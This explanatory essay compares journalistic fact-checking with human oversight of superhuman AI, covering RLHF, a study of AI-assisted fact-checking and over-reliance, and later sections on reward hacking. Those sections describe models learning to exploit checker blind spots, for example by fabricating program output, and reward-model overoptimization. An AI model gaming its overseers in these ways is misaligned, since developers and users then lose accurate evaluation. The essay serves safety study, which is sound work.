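# Where the comparison between fact-checking and overseeing superhuman AI breaks down

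## What fact-checkers do and why AI overseers look to them

Fact-checking means judging whether a factual claim is true by comparing it with evidence. Most professional fact-checkers are journalists, and they often have to judge claims by people who know the subject far better than they do. AI safety researchers face a similar problem. Developers use the judgement of human raters to train and test AI systems, and as the systems improve, the raters increasingly judge work they could not have produced themselves. If a reporter without a medical degree can catch a physician's error, perhaps a person can also catch the errors of a superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms the best human experts at the task in question. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used fact-checking as a test case because of this parallel. How far the parallel holds depends on what makes fact-checking work.

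### One fact-check, from claim to correction

On 28 November 2025, Vinay Prasad, a physician who then headed the vaccine division of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), emailed the division's staff that "at least 10 children" had died because of COVID-19 vaccination. Several news outlets obtained the email the same day. He used the deaths to justify stricter rules for approving vaccines. FactCheck.org, a nonprofit site owned by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, examined the claim in *Unpacking the FDA’s Black Friday Vaccine Memo*.

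Fact-checkers cannot check every claim, so they begin by choosing one. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the questions that staff at PolitiFact, another American site, ask when they choose. They consider whether the statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it is significant, whether others will repeat it, and whether an ordinary person who heard it would wonder if it is true. Prasad's statement passes easily because it is a count, it came from a senior official, and it was already in the news.

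Next the checker asks the speaker for evidence. FactCheck.org's *Our Process* puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, and if the speaker's evidence holds up, the staff drop the matter. Holan (2022), in *PolitiFact’s checklist for thorough fact-checking*, adds that people seldom make a claim up entirely, so whatever they relied on is a good place to start looking. In this case, the FDA did not answer FactCheck.org, and its parent department did not answer a separate request from PolitiFact. Prasad's email left out the children's ages, the causes of death and which vaccine each child had received.

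The third step is to find primary sources, such as roll-call votes for a claim about a senator's record or official employment data for a claim about jobs. Here the most important sources were the case files, which the checkers could not see, and they worked from public information instead. The deaths came from VAERS, a reporting system that accepts unvetted reports from anyone, so a report does not show that a vaccine caused the death. Government safety reviewers had said in June that they saw no increased risk of death after vaccination. But a Korean study had identified 21 deaths from vaccine-related inflammation of the heart muscle among 44 million vaccinated people. Some deaths among American children were therefore conceivable, though Prasad had not shown that there were ten.

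Fact-checkers then consult experts, and Holan advises asking each of them to name someone they respect who might disagree. FactCheck.org's reporters spoke to, among others, Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who had overseen VAERS at the FDA for about a decade. Ellenberg focused on the word "possible" in the email, where Prasad had counted ten deaths with a "likely/probable/possible" link to vaccination. Nobody can ever prove that a vaccine did not contribute to a death, so almost any death might count as possibly linked. That left the question of how many of the ten were only "possible" cases. The question is simple in hindsight, but a general reporter could easily have missed it.

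FactCheck.org concluded that Prasad had given too little information for anyone to verify the claim, but did not call it false. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire. Ballotpedia describes the same scale, citing PolitiFact's methodology from August 2025. The writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. At FactCheck.org, four people who had no part in the reporting review most stories before publication.

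Fact-checkers can revise a check after publishing it. FactCheck.org updates a story when new information materially changes it, and adds a dated note explaining why. PolitiFact reconvenes its panel if a mistake is serious enough to threaten the rating, and keeps a public list of the checks it has corrected or updated. New information about the ten children later became public in an attachment to a senator's letter. It was a review of 96 reported deaths, which FDA safety scientists had finished on 5 December. They classed none of the deaths as certainly due to vaccination, two as probably due to it, five as possibly, 62 as unlikely to be, and 27 as impossible to assess. These figures appear in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece openly hostile to Prasad's email, but the counts are the FDA scientists' own, and BioSpace's *Prasad’s Claim of 10 Pediatric Deaths From COVID-19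 Shots Overblown* gives the same range of zero to seven. Even the highest count, seven, is below ten, and most of those seven are the kind of case Ellenberg had asked about.

Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes a profession in a growing crisis of legitimacy, with generally modest measured effects on audiences and authoritarian governments now running "fact-checking" projects of their own. The comparison with AI oversight concerns whether the checker reaches the right verdict, not whether audiences listen, because an AI developer who commissions a verdict already intends to act on it.

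### How human judgement gets into an AI system

An overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who judges an AI system's outputs for training, testing or monitoring. In training, the overseer's judgement usually enters through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater marks which one is better. Raters are slow and training needs a great many judgements, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. It assigns each answer a score r, and in the usual version the developers fit the scores so that

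P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores two points higher, the chance is about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the original model, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher scores. The formula does not include whether an answer is true, so truth affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed it and preferred it.

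In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could no longer skip requests that lay far outside their knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who receives a niche question about cardiology. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new guidelines told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the missing expertise. Such a rater can tell whether the answer is clear and addresses the question, but can't tell whether the dose is right without looking it up.

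The cardiology case shows a person judging an answer on an unfamiliar subject, but it does not establish that this person's rating trained Gemini. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's response when a rater later told The Guardian about working on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google said that its raters' feedback helps to measure its systems but does "not directly impact" its models. Not all raters are novices, either. OpenAI also has people rate its AI, according to Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

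A cardiologist can check an AI model's answers about cardiology for as long as cardiologists know more than the model. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when the AI system is more capable than whoever judges it. Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean coping with a large number of outputs. The worry is that unreliable feedback rewards behaviour that looks good but isn't, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Most proposed remedies use AI to help the human overseer. For instance, an AI critic points out flaws in another system's answer, or two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less informed human judge, a procedure known as debate.

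### Why researchers chose fact-checking

Researchers need to test these methods before anyone depends on them, using a task that people find hard but whose right answers can be established. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, gave three reasons for the team's choice of factuality. It is a safety problem, since deployed models state falsehoods. It is hard for human raters, so a good method has room to show an improvement. And although fact-checking is "nuanced and complicated", its answers are arguably more objective than judgements of preference or quality. The last reason matters most for an experiment, because researchers can tell whether an AI assistant misled someone only if they can establish the right answer, as they can for the year of a treaty but not for which of two poems is better.

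Bridgers called the design a sandwich. Ordinary raters are at the bottom, weaker at fact-checking than the AI assistant that helps them, and expert fact-checkers are at the top, stronger than the assistant. The design tests whether the raters and the assistant together can match the experts. Jain and colleagues ran the experiments on sentences that Gemini had written, and scored every rating against a reference label, the verdict researchers treat as correct when measuring accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) later extended the approach beyond fact-checking and found only small gains, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) builds on both studies.

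Sam Bowman, a researcher working with colleagues at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, had set out a more ambitious goal in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted a method for getting language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer". For a new disease, he suggested, a model might combine what is known well enough to propose better candidate drugs than any human could, but the proposal is of little use if nobody can tell whether to believe it. In his approach, that trust comes from human supervision, so whenever people rely on an answer, a human should have understood why it is correct.

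The judge in this scheme may decline to decide, and Bowman was content to leave many questions open as long as the judge was right on the ones that were decided. FactCheck.org's reporters similarly declined to call the claim about the ten children either true or false. But Bowman did not assume that the model would act in good faith, much as fact-checkers can't assume it of politicians. Asked why debate should be better than something like peer review, where people defend what they actually believe, Bowman answered that a model's motives may be alien, and that a criminal trial is the closer parallel because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

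### The comparison as an argument

Neither Bridgers nor Bowman laid the comparison out step by step. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People who are not experts judge experts' factual claims with useful accuracy.
2. They do so by methods that do not require expertise equal to the speaker's.
3. Those methods work when certain conditions hold.
4. The oversight of superhuman AI meets those conditions, or developers can arrange matters so that it does.
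5. Therefore overseers can judge the claims of superhuman AI with useful accuracy, by the same methods.

The argument is strong partly because its conclusion is modest, allowing the overseer to make mistakes and to withhold a verdict. It also answers the quickest objection, that an AI system is nothing like a politician. If the methods work because of the circumstances in which speaker and checker meet, a difference between people and machines matters only where it changes those circumstances, and the objector has to say where.

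Fact-checkers' archives make the first premise look better supported than it is. The FDA case came out well, but it is one case. No one can calculate an accuracy rate from the published record, because checkers pick claims they already suspect and FactCheck.org drops those that turn out to be accurate. A site that called every claim false would look quite accurate on such a sample. Measuring accuracy requires a set of true and false claims with reference labels, which Jain and colleagues assembled.

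Another vaccine claim illustrates the second premise. In August 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that a recent study "very strongly supports" splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots. He did not name the study, and his department did not respond when asked. *RFK Jr. Falsely Claims New Evidence Supports Splitting MMR Vaccine* describes how FactCheck.org's reporters searched PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, and found no such study. They did find a paper that Kennedy might have meant, in a journal that PubMed did not index. One of the paper's authors was Andrew Wakefield, who had fraudulently proposed a link between the vaccine and autism in 1998. A reporter can establish all of that without knowing immunology. To judge the paper's contents, though, the reporters turned to a Danish epidemiologist, who said that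 it held no evidence for splitting the vaccine. So the premise is true of the checker but not of the whole procedure, which relied on an expert. Holan concedes that on some scientific topics "only experts can point the way to solid conclusions".

The third and fourth premises both depend on four conditions, and the case of the ten children met all of them.

Prasad may have chosen some words with critics in mind, but nobody had put him through thousands of rounds of practice and kept the statements that got past FactCheck.org. RLHF comes close to doing that to a model. Developers are training against the evaluator when they adjust a system to score higher with the same judge they rely on to tell whether its outputs are good.

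Errors in fact-checking come to light, as when the FDA scientists' review surfaced and anyone could compare it with what Prasad had written and with the fact-checkers' assessment of his claims. If errors stayed hidden, fact-checkers could not apply a corrections policy or learn which kinds of claim they get wrong.

Fact-checkers can consult independent experts. Ellenberg, for example, had run the reporting system in question and was not involved in the email. An overseer of superhuman AI would need someone or something knowledgeable enough to help and unlikely to share the AI's mistakes.

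Finally, the gap in ability between speaker and checker is limited. Much of Prasad's advantage came from seeing files that the reporters could not, and it shrank once the review was out. The rest came from medical training, which other physicians share and can explain in words a reporter can follow. Bowman raised the possibility of a gap that no explanation could close, and said "we're stuck" if even the shortest sound case for the right answer is more than a human judge can follow.

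## How well fact-checking works on today's AI answers

The best evidence for the comparison between fact-checking and AI oversight is the study by Jain and colleagues, in which ordinary people with a search engine judged what an AI system said.

### The sentences, the raters and the AI checker

The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. The paper's example is an answer that attributes the green color of some lakes to phosphorus and nitrogen and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. If any of the three found nothing to check in a sentence, the researchers dropped it.

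The team recruited the people whose accuracy it was measuring through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. It screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Participants took a short tutorial, passed a comprehension quiz and then researched each sentence online. They could label it accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the analysis treated the last three as "inaccurate". The team scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so participants got no credit for the kind of restraint FactCheck.org showed over the ten children.

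The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on worked examples by skilled raters. Much as a reporter would, it splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each one, selects quotations, explains what they show, and gives a verdict on each claim and then on the whole sentence. The sentence passes only if every claim in it does. A separate program checks that the quotations appear in the search results.

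The researchers ran this procedure 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with faulty formatting, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict among these runs as the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence, which could therefore range from 50 to 100 per cent.

The AI checker agreed with the reference label on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and individual raters on 75.1 per cent. Taking the majority of the roughly five human ratings per sentence raised the human score to 80.6 per cent. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same vote, which is still below the AI.) Non-experts can thus judge an AI system's factual claims with useful accuracy, at least when the claims are everyday ones like these. But a developer who wanted only the most accurate verdicts would have used the AI checker alone.

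### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

People could still add something if they did better on the sentences the AI checker found hardest. On 280 sentences its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, meaning that its runs were close to evenly split. There it scored only 60.5 per cent, while the majority vote of the human raters scored 71.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 per cent and used the human verdict everywhere else. The benefit of routing sentences in this way is easy to calculate:

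gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them).

The 280 sentences made up 14.6 per cent of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them. This raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, a small but statistically significant improvement. The gain depended on the AI's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy, and on people finding the same sentences less difficult than the AI did.

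The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. A range of other thresholds below 74 per cent also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact choice. It may not generalize to other tasks, though. On broader mixtures of tasks, routing by confidence gained 0.4 points in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and nothing on average in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

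A more serious limit, which the headline accuracy doesn't show, is that routing by confidence only catches mistakes that show up as disagreement between the AI checker's runs. The checker was wrong on roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and its scores imply that only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. On the other 125 or so, most of its runs had agreed on the wrong verdict, so no human would ever look at them under this scheme. An overseer also has to worry about mistakes that an AI system makes consistently, and those were more than half of the total even here.

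### Help that makes people worse

The AI checker misjudged about two in five of the 280 hard sentences, but the search results and quotations in its reports might still help people rate them. To test this, the team ran ten versions of the rating task with different groups. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw various parts of the reports, along with warnings that they could be misleading.

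The danger in such help is over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as accepting incorrect AI advice. It describes under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often people agree with a wrong AI overstates the problem, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, Jain and colleagues counted a display as causing over-reliance if raters who saw it did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. They counted whatever error remained on the sentences the AI had got right as under-reliance.

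The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. "Evidence" means the quotations the AI checker selected, with links to their sources. Raters who saw evidence also saw the search results. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group could easily have been due to chance.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
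| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Reasoning and/or confidence, no verdict (two displays) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
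| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the AI when the display included its evidence, reasoning and verdicts. When the AI was right, they were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people working alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to about 45 per cent, a figure calculated from the other two in that row. On questions with two possible answers, that is worse than guessing, so a plausible written argument for the wrong verdict lowered their accuracy by more than their own research had raised it.

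Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, this display looked harmless on average. Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's two lead authors, had described this problem in *Scalable Oversight* in July 2024, before the team had results to share. She said that assistance may seem to help overall until one separates the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. The average becomes more misleading as AI systems improve. If the effects stayed the same size but the AI were right on nine sentences in ten, the same display would raise average accuracy by more than ten points while still misleading people about the tenth sentence, the error they were supposed to catch.

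Showing the evidence without the verdict avoided this. It raised accuracy to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right and did not detectably lower it where the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can choose good quotations and still reach the wrong verdict, while a person reading the same quotations may draw a better conclusion. This can't be confirmed from the paper, because the researchers sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right and did not check each step that led to it.

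Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from relying too much on the AI. In a further set of experiments, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their verdicts right. Offering this bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same incentive. Every kind of assistance also made raters slower than working alone, and they took longest when they saw search results without any selected evidence.

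Evidence was the only display that significantly improved accuracy across all 280 sentences, but this result could be due to chance. With nine displays compared against one baseline, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong even if no display had an effect. (This estimate treats the nine comparisons as independent, which they were not quite.) Evidence significantly outperformed only two of the other displays, the debate between two reports and the verdict with a confidence score.

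Another study did find a difference between evidence and argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles. The researchers had made 30 per cent of the answers wrong, so a perfect checker would have accepted 70 per cent. People who saw an AI-written explanation accepted 86.5 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent among those who saw three passages retrieved from the article and 71.5 per cent among those who saw the whole article. The explanations also made people worse at spotting the wrong answers. This was a tougher test than Jain and colleagues set, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, correct or not. The people who saw retrieved passages were slightly too suspicious, which is also a fault, but a safer one.

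In *Show me the evidence*, an experiment with 208 participants, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that people judging an AI fact-checker's output named the underlying documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. But participants used the documents less often when the system also gave a written explanation. If an overseer offers raters both, many may rely on the explanation alone.

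### What happened when the raters had practice

The most accurate combination in the study sent the 280 hard sentences to people who could see the AI's evidence and used the majority vote of their ratings. It reached 91.3 per cent accuracy across all 1,918 sentences. The formula for routing implies that the majority votes were right on about 85 per cent of the hard sentences, far above the 73.3 per cent that individuals with the same display had scored. Voting explains some of the increase, and the researchers suggest that practice may also explain some of it, because they had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before.

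A later wave of experiments supports that suggestion. The team again opened the work to the whole pool of raters, many of whom had done this task or similar ones for other teams. Without help, individuals matched the reference label on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1, and their majority vote matched it on 85.8 per cent. On the 280 hard sentences, unaided individuals scored 74.1 per cent, slightly better than the earlier group scored with evidence.

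For these raters, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Without the confidence score, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Routing still raised overall accuracy, from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 90.3 per cent with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who saw evidence. So most of the study's lasting benefit came from giving people the right sentences to judge rather than from the AI's help in judging them.

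This supports the comparison with fact-checking in one respect, since it suggests that people can learn to check well without becoming experts in every subject. But the AI checker in the study stayed the same while the people improved, and in practice developers keep releasing better models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and found that it scored 86.7 per cent on questions that require searching the web, against 69.4 per cent for the human majority. That majority came from a different group answering different questions, so the gaps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a display or threshold that worked for one pairing of raters and AI would need testing again for the next.

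### What the researchers could take for granted

All of these percentages depend on the reference labels. Jain and colleagues trusted theirs because trained raters had produced them, and because the researchers had checked some by hand and found them very accurate. They counted the AI as wrong whenever it disagreed with a label. That is reasonable if three careful people are nearly always right about questions such as whether phosphorus feeds algae. But a superhuman AI would sometimes be right when the three people were wrong, and this scoring would count those correct answers as errors.

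The authors warn that this kind of research will become harder as AI improves, because reference labels will be harder to collect from experts. They write that researchers may need new ways of producing the labels if they can no longer tell an AI's ratings from an expert's by their quality. The authors suspect there may already be no good way to produce labels for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

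Fact-checking AI answers is already difficult in specialist research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims in the reports that they already knew to be true or false, many of them true sentences they had altered to make false. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of these hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent over four rounds in which AI systems challenged existing labels with evidence and the specialists ruled on each challenge. This suggests that experts are better at ruling on challenges to labels than at labelling claims for the first time. But the resulting labels depend a good deal on AI systems, so they are a less independent standard for judging AI.

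The sentences in Jain and colleagues' study also had answers that someone could find. The researchers told raters to treat a claim as accurate if no reputable source contradicted it, and built both the human task and the AI checker around web search. Web search works for claims about lakes and vitamins because other people have already done the underlying science. If an AI system proposed a drug for a new disease, as in Sam Bowman's example, a search might find no reputable source for or against it. Showing evidence without a verdict, the most promising display in the study, works only if the evidence exists and a layperson can follow it.

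No one had trained the AI checker to mislead its users. It learned by imitating careful human fact-checkers, and no part of its training rewarded it for getting a false verdict accepted. Human approval did play a small part in what raters saw. For each sentence, the team took the reports from all the runs that had reached the winning verdict and showed the one that a reward model trained on human preferences scored highest. The over-reliance in the study therefore involved reports chosen partly for their appeal to people, but the team chose each from only a few dozen candidates and did not train the AI further on the result.

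## How training exploits a checker's mistakes

A PolitiFact fact-check may embarrass a senator, but it doesn't change the knowledge and habits that produced the claim unless the senator decides to take it seriously. RLHF, by contrast, adjusts the model towards whatever the overseer approves, so when the overseer approves a wrong answer, similar wrong answers tend to become more common.

### A checker that becomes less reliable without changing

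Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A checker accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 87 per cent of the answers it accepts are right.

The 20 per cent is an average across different kinds of wrong answer. Suppose 320 of the 400 wrong answers contain plain mistakes, such as a wrong date, and the checker accepts only 5 per cent of them. The other 80 cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, and the checker accepts 80 per cent of those because it confirms that the source exists but seldom reads it closely. Misused sources are this checker's blind spot, a kind of wrong answer that it accepts systematically rather than by chance.

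Now the developers train the model to win the checker's approval. Suppose the model learns nothing about the subject and still gets 600 answers right, but most of its wrong answers now misuse a source.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accepted) | 600 (540) | 600 (540) |
| Plain mistakes (accepted) | 320 (16) | 80 (4) |
| Misused sources (accepted) | 80 (64) | 320 (256) |
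| Approval rate | 62% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 87% | 67.5% |

The checker now accepts 65 per cent of wrong answers, although it is no worse than before at judging any given answer. Someone who trusts the accepted answers will now be misled about one time in three, up from one in eight, even though the 18-point rise in approval looks like progress.

### Random errors and blind spots

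If the checker had accepted every wrong answer with the same 20 per cent chance, whatever the mistake, the model would have gained nothing by swapping one kind of mistake for another. It could have raised its approval only by being right more often, since a right answer has a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers, that random errors weaken the training signal, scaling it by the difference between these two rates, here 70 points. Training is slower but still heads in the right direction. Inside the blind spot the difference is only 10 points, so the model has little to gain from replacing a misused source with a right answer.

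In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and introduced faults one at a time. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still mostly did the arithmetic correctly, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a computer program and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", against 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker.

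The checker's error rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers close to the correct one, and then only those close on one side, either too high or too low. The one-sided checker made fewer errors before training, but training against it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

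Random errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that researchers trained with the verdicts reversed on 40 per cent of the questions. It still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, only four points below its score with correct verdicts. But another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 per cent. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

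A blind spot matters in training only if the model produces answers that fall into it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which blind spot a model would exploit first by multiplying how often it already gave that kind of answer by how often the checker accepted it. In the example above, misused sources get 64 approvals per 1,000 answers and plain mistakes get 16, so the model should exploit misused sources first, even though they start out four times rarer. In the study's main experiments, models exploited a blind spot in 12 training runs. The product correctly predicted which one in all 12, while the checker's acceptance rate alone did so in six. A few hundred rewarded answers were enough for a model to learn to exploit a blind spot, and when the researchers blocked that one, the model learned to exploit another.

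Lyu and colleagues used one small model, and they had to teach it the bad answers beforehand because it almost never gave them on its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that models exploited some planted biases but not others, probably because the behaviour those biases rewarded was too rare. So a checker's blind spots may do no harm if the model never produces the answers that would exploit them. But this protection is weaker on hard questions. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where the model seldom gave answers that deserved approval, so each undeserved approval had more influence. Questions that are hard for the model are also likely to be hard for its overseer.

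The checkers in these experiments were programs or AI models, so experiments with human judges are needed to show whether training exploits people's mistakes as readily.

### Why the highest score overstates quality

A checker that gives scores instead of verdicts can mislead a developer even if it has no blind spot. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. If a developer picks an answer because of its high score, its expected quality is

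quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and half of the apparent gain is error. For example, the best-scoring of 100 answers will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, in units where the standard deviation of quality is one. Only about 1.8 of those points are quality. The rest is there because an answer with a large error in its favour is more likely to come top.

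This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is mild here because quality still rises with the score, though only half as fast as the score suggests. Quality falls only if the errors break the assumptions. If very large errors are more common than very high quality, the top scores come almost entirely from error, and the quality of the chosen answers falls back towards the average. It can fall below the average if the features that fool the checker also make answers worse, as the imitation programs did in the arithmetic experiment.

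Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of such a fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and looked at what happened to the true score. They measured the amount of optimization by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. When they optimized by picking the best of n answers, the gain in true score followed

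gain = d(α − βd), with d = √K,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more data reduced the loss.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-shaped errors could not have produced the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Some of their models did best after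 seeing only a quarter of the training data.

### What more ratings can buy

If reward models go wrong because they have seen too few ratings, the natural response is to collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on how much this can achieve. In their simplified model, where the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, the gain in true quality satisfies

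gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of times a rater compared two answers, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K is again the amount of optimization, which the developers now treat as a budget.

The bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given question, so the developer can do no better than choose the best of them. The best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, a margin that grows very slowly with n. The budget K limits selection in a similar way, because it allows roughly as much selection as choosing among e^K answers.

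In the generous case where every answer is relevant to every question (p = 1), and with K large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 4.9σ for 100,000 comparisons. A million comparisons raise it by 9 per cent, to 5.4σ. Doubling the 4.9σ ceiling would take about 8 × 10^20 comparisons.

These figures are upper limits, but experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons followed the predicted shape closely. The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed about a third of the labels. For their smallest reward model, they could not tell whether growth followed √(log M) or log M, but both fitted far better than M or √M, and both imply steeply diminishing returns.

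Extra ratings also don't justify optimizing much harder. The bound suggests keeping K roughly in line with log(pM), so ten times as many ratings allow for raising K by about 2.3. Beyond that, the developer is mostly selecting for the reward model's errors.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels in these experiments, and its preferences counted as the truth. The result therefore concerns how well a reward model can learn what the raters prefer, and does not cover cases where the raters are wrong. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in their own work.

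More ratings can make a shared blind spot worse. Suppose a large panel judges the 1,000 answers by majority vote in place of the single checker. Each member has the same acceptance rates as that checker and votes independently on each answer. The vote removes random errors, so the panel accepts practically every right answer and rejects practically every plain mistake. But because each member accepts 80 per cent of misused sources, the panel accepts practically all of them. Before training, 600 of the 680 accepted answers are right, or 88 per cent, which is slightly better than with one checker. After training, 600 of the 920 accepted answers are right, or 65 per cent, which is slightly worse than with one checker.

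Developers can also collect ratings of the model's latest answers during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that has drifted from its raters' judgments, but they won't help if the raters can't recognize a misused source.

### Whether human speakers adapt too

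Politicians and publicists also learn from fact-checks. A campaign whose claim is rated False can reword it to be literally true but just as misleading. If people already do this and fact-checking still works, perhaps training against an overseer is nothing new.

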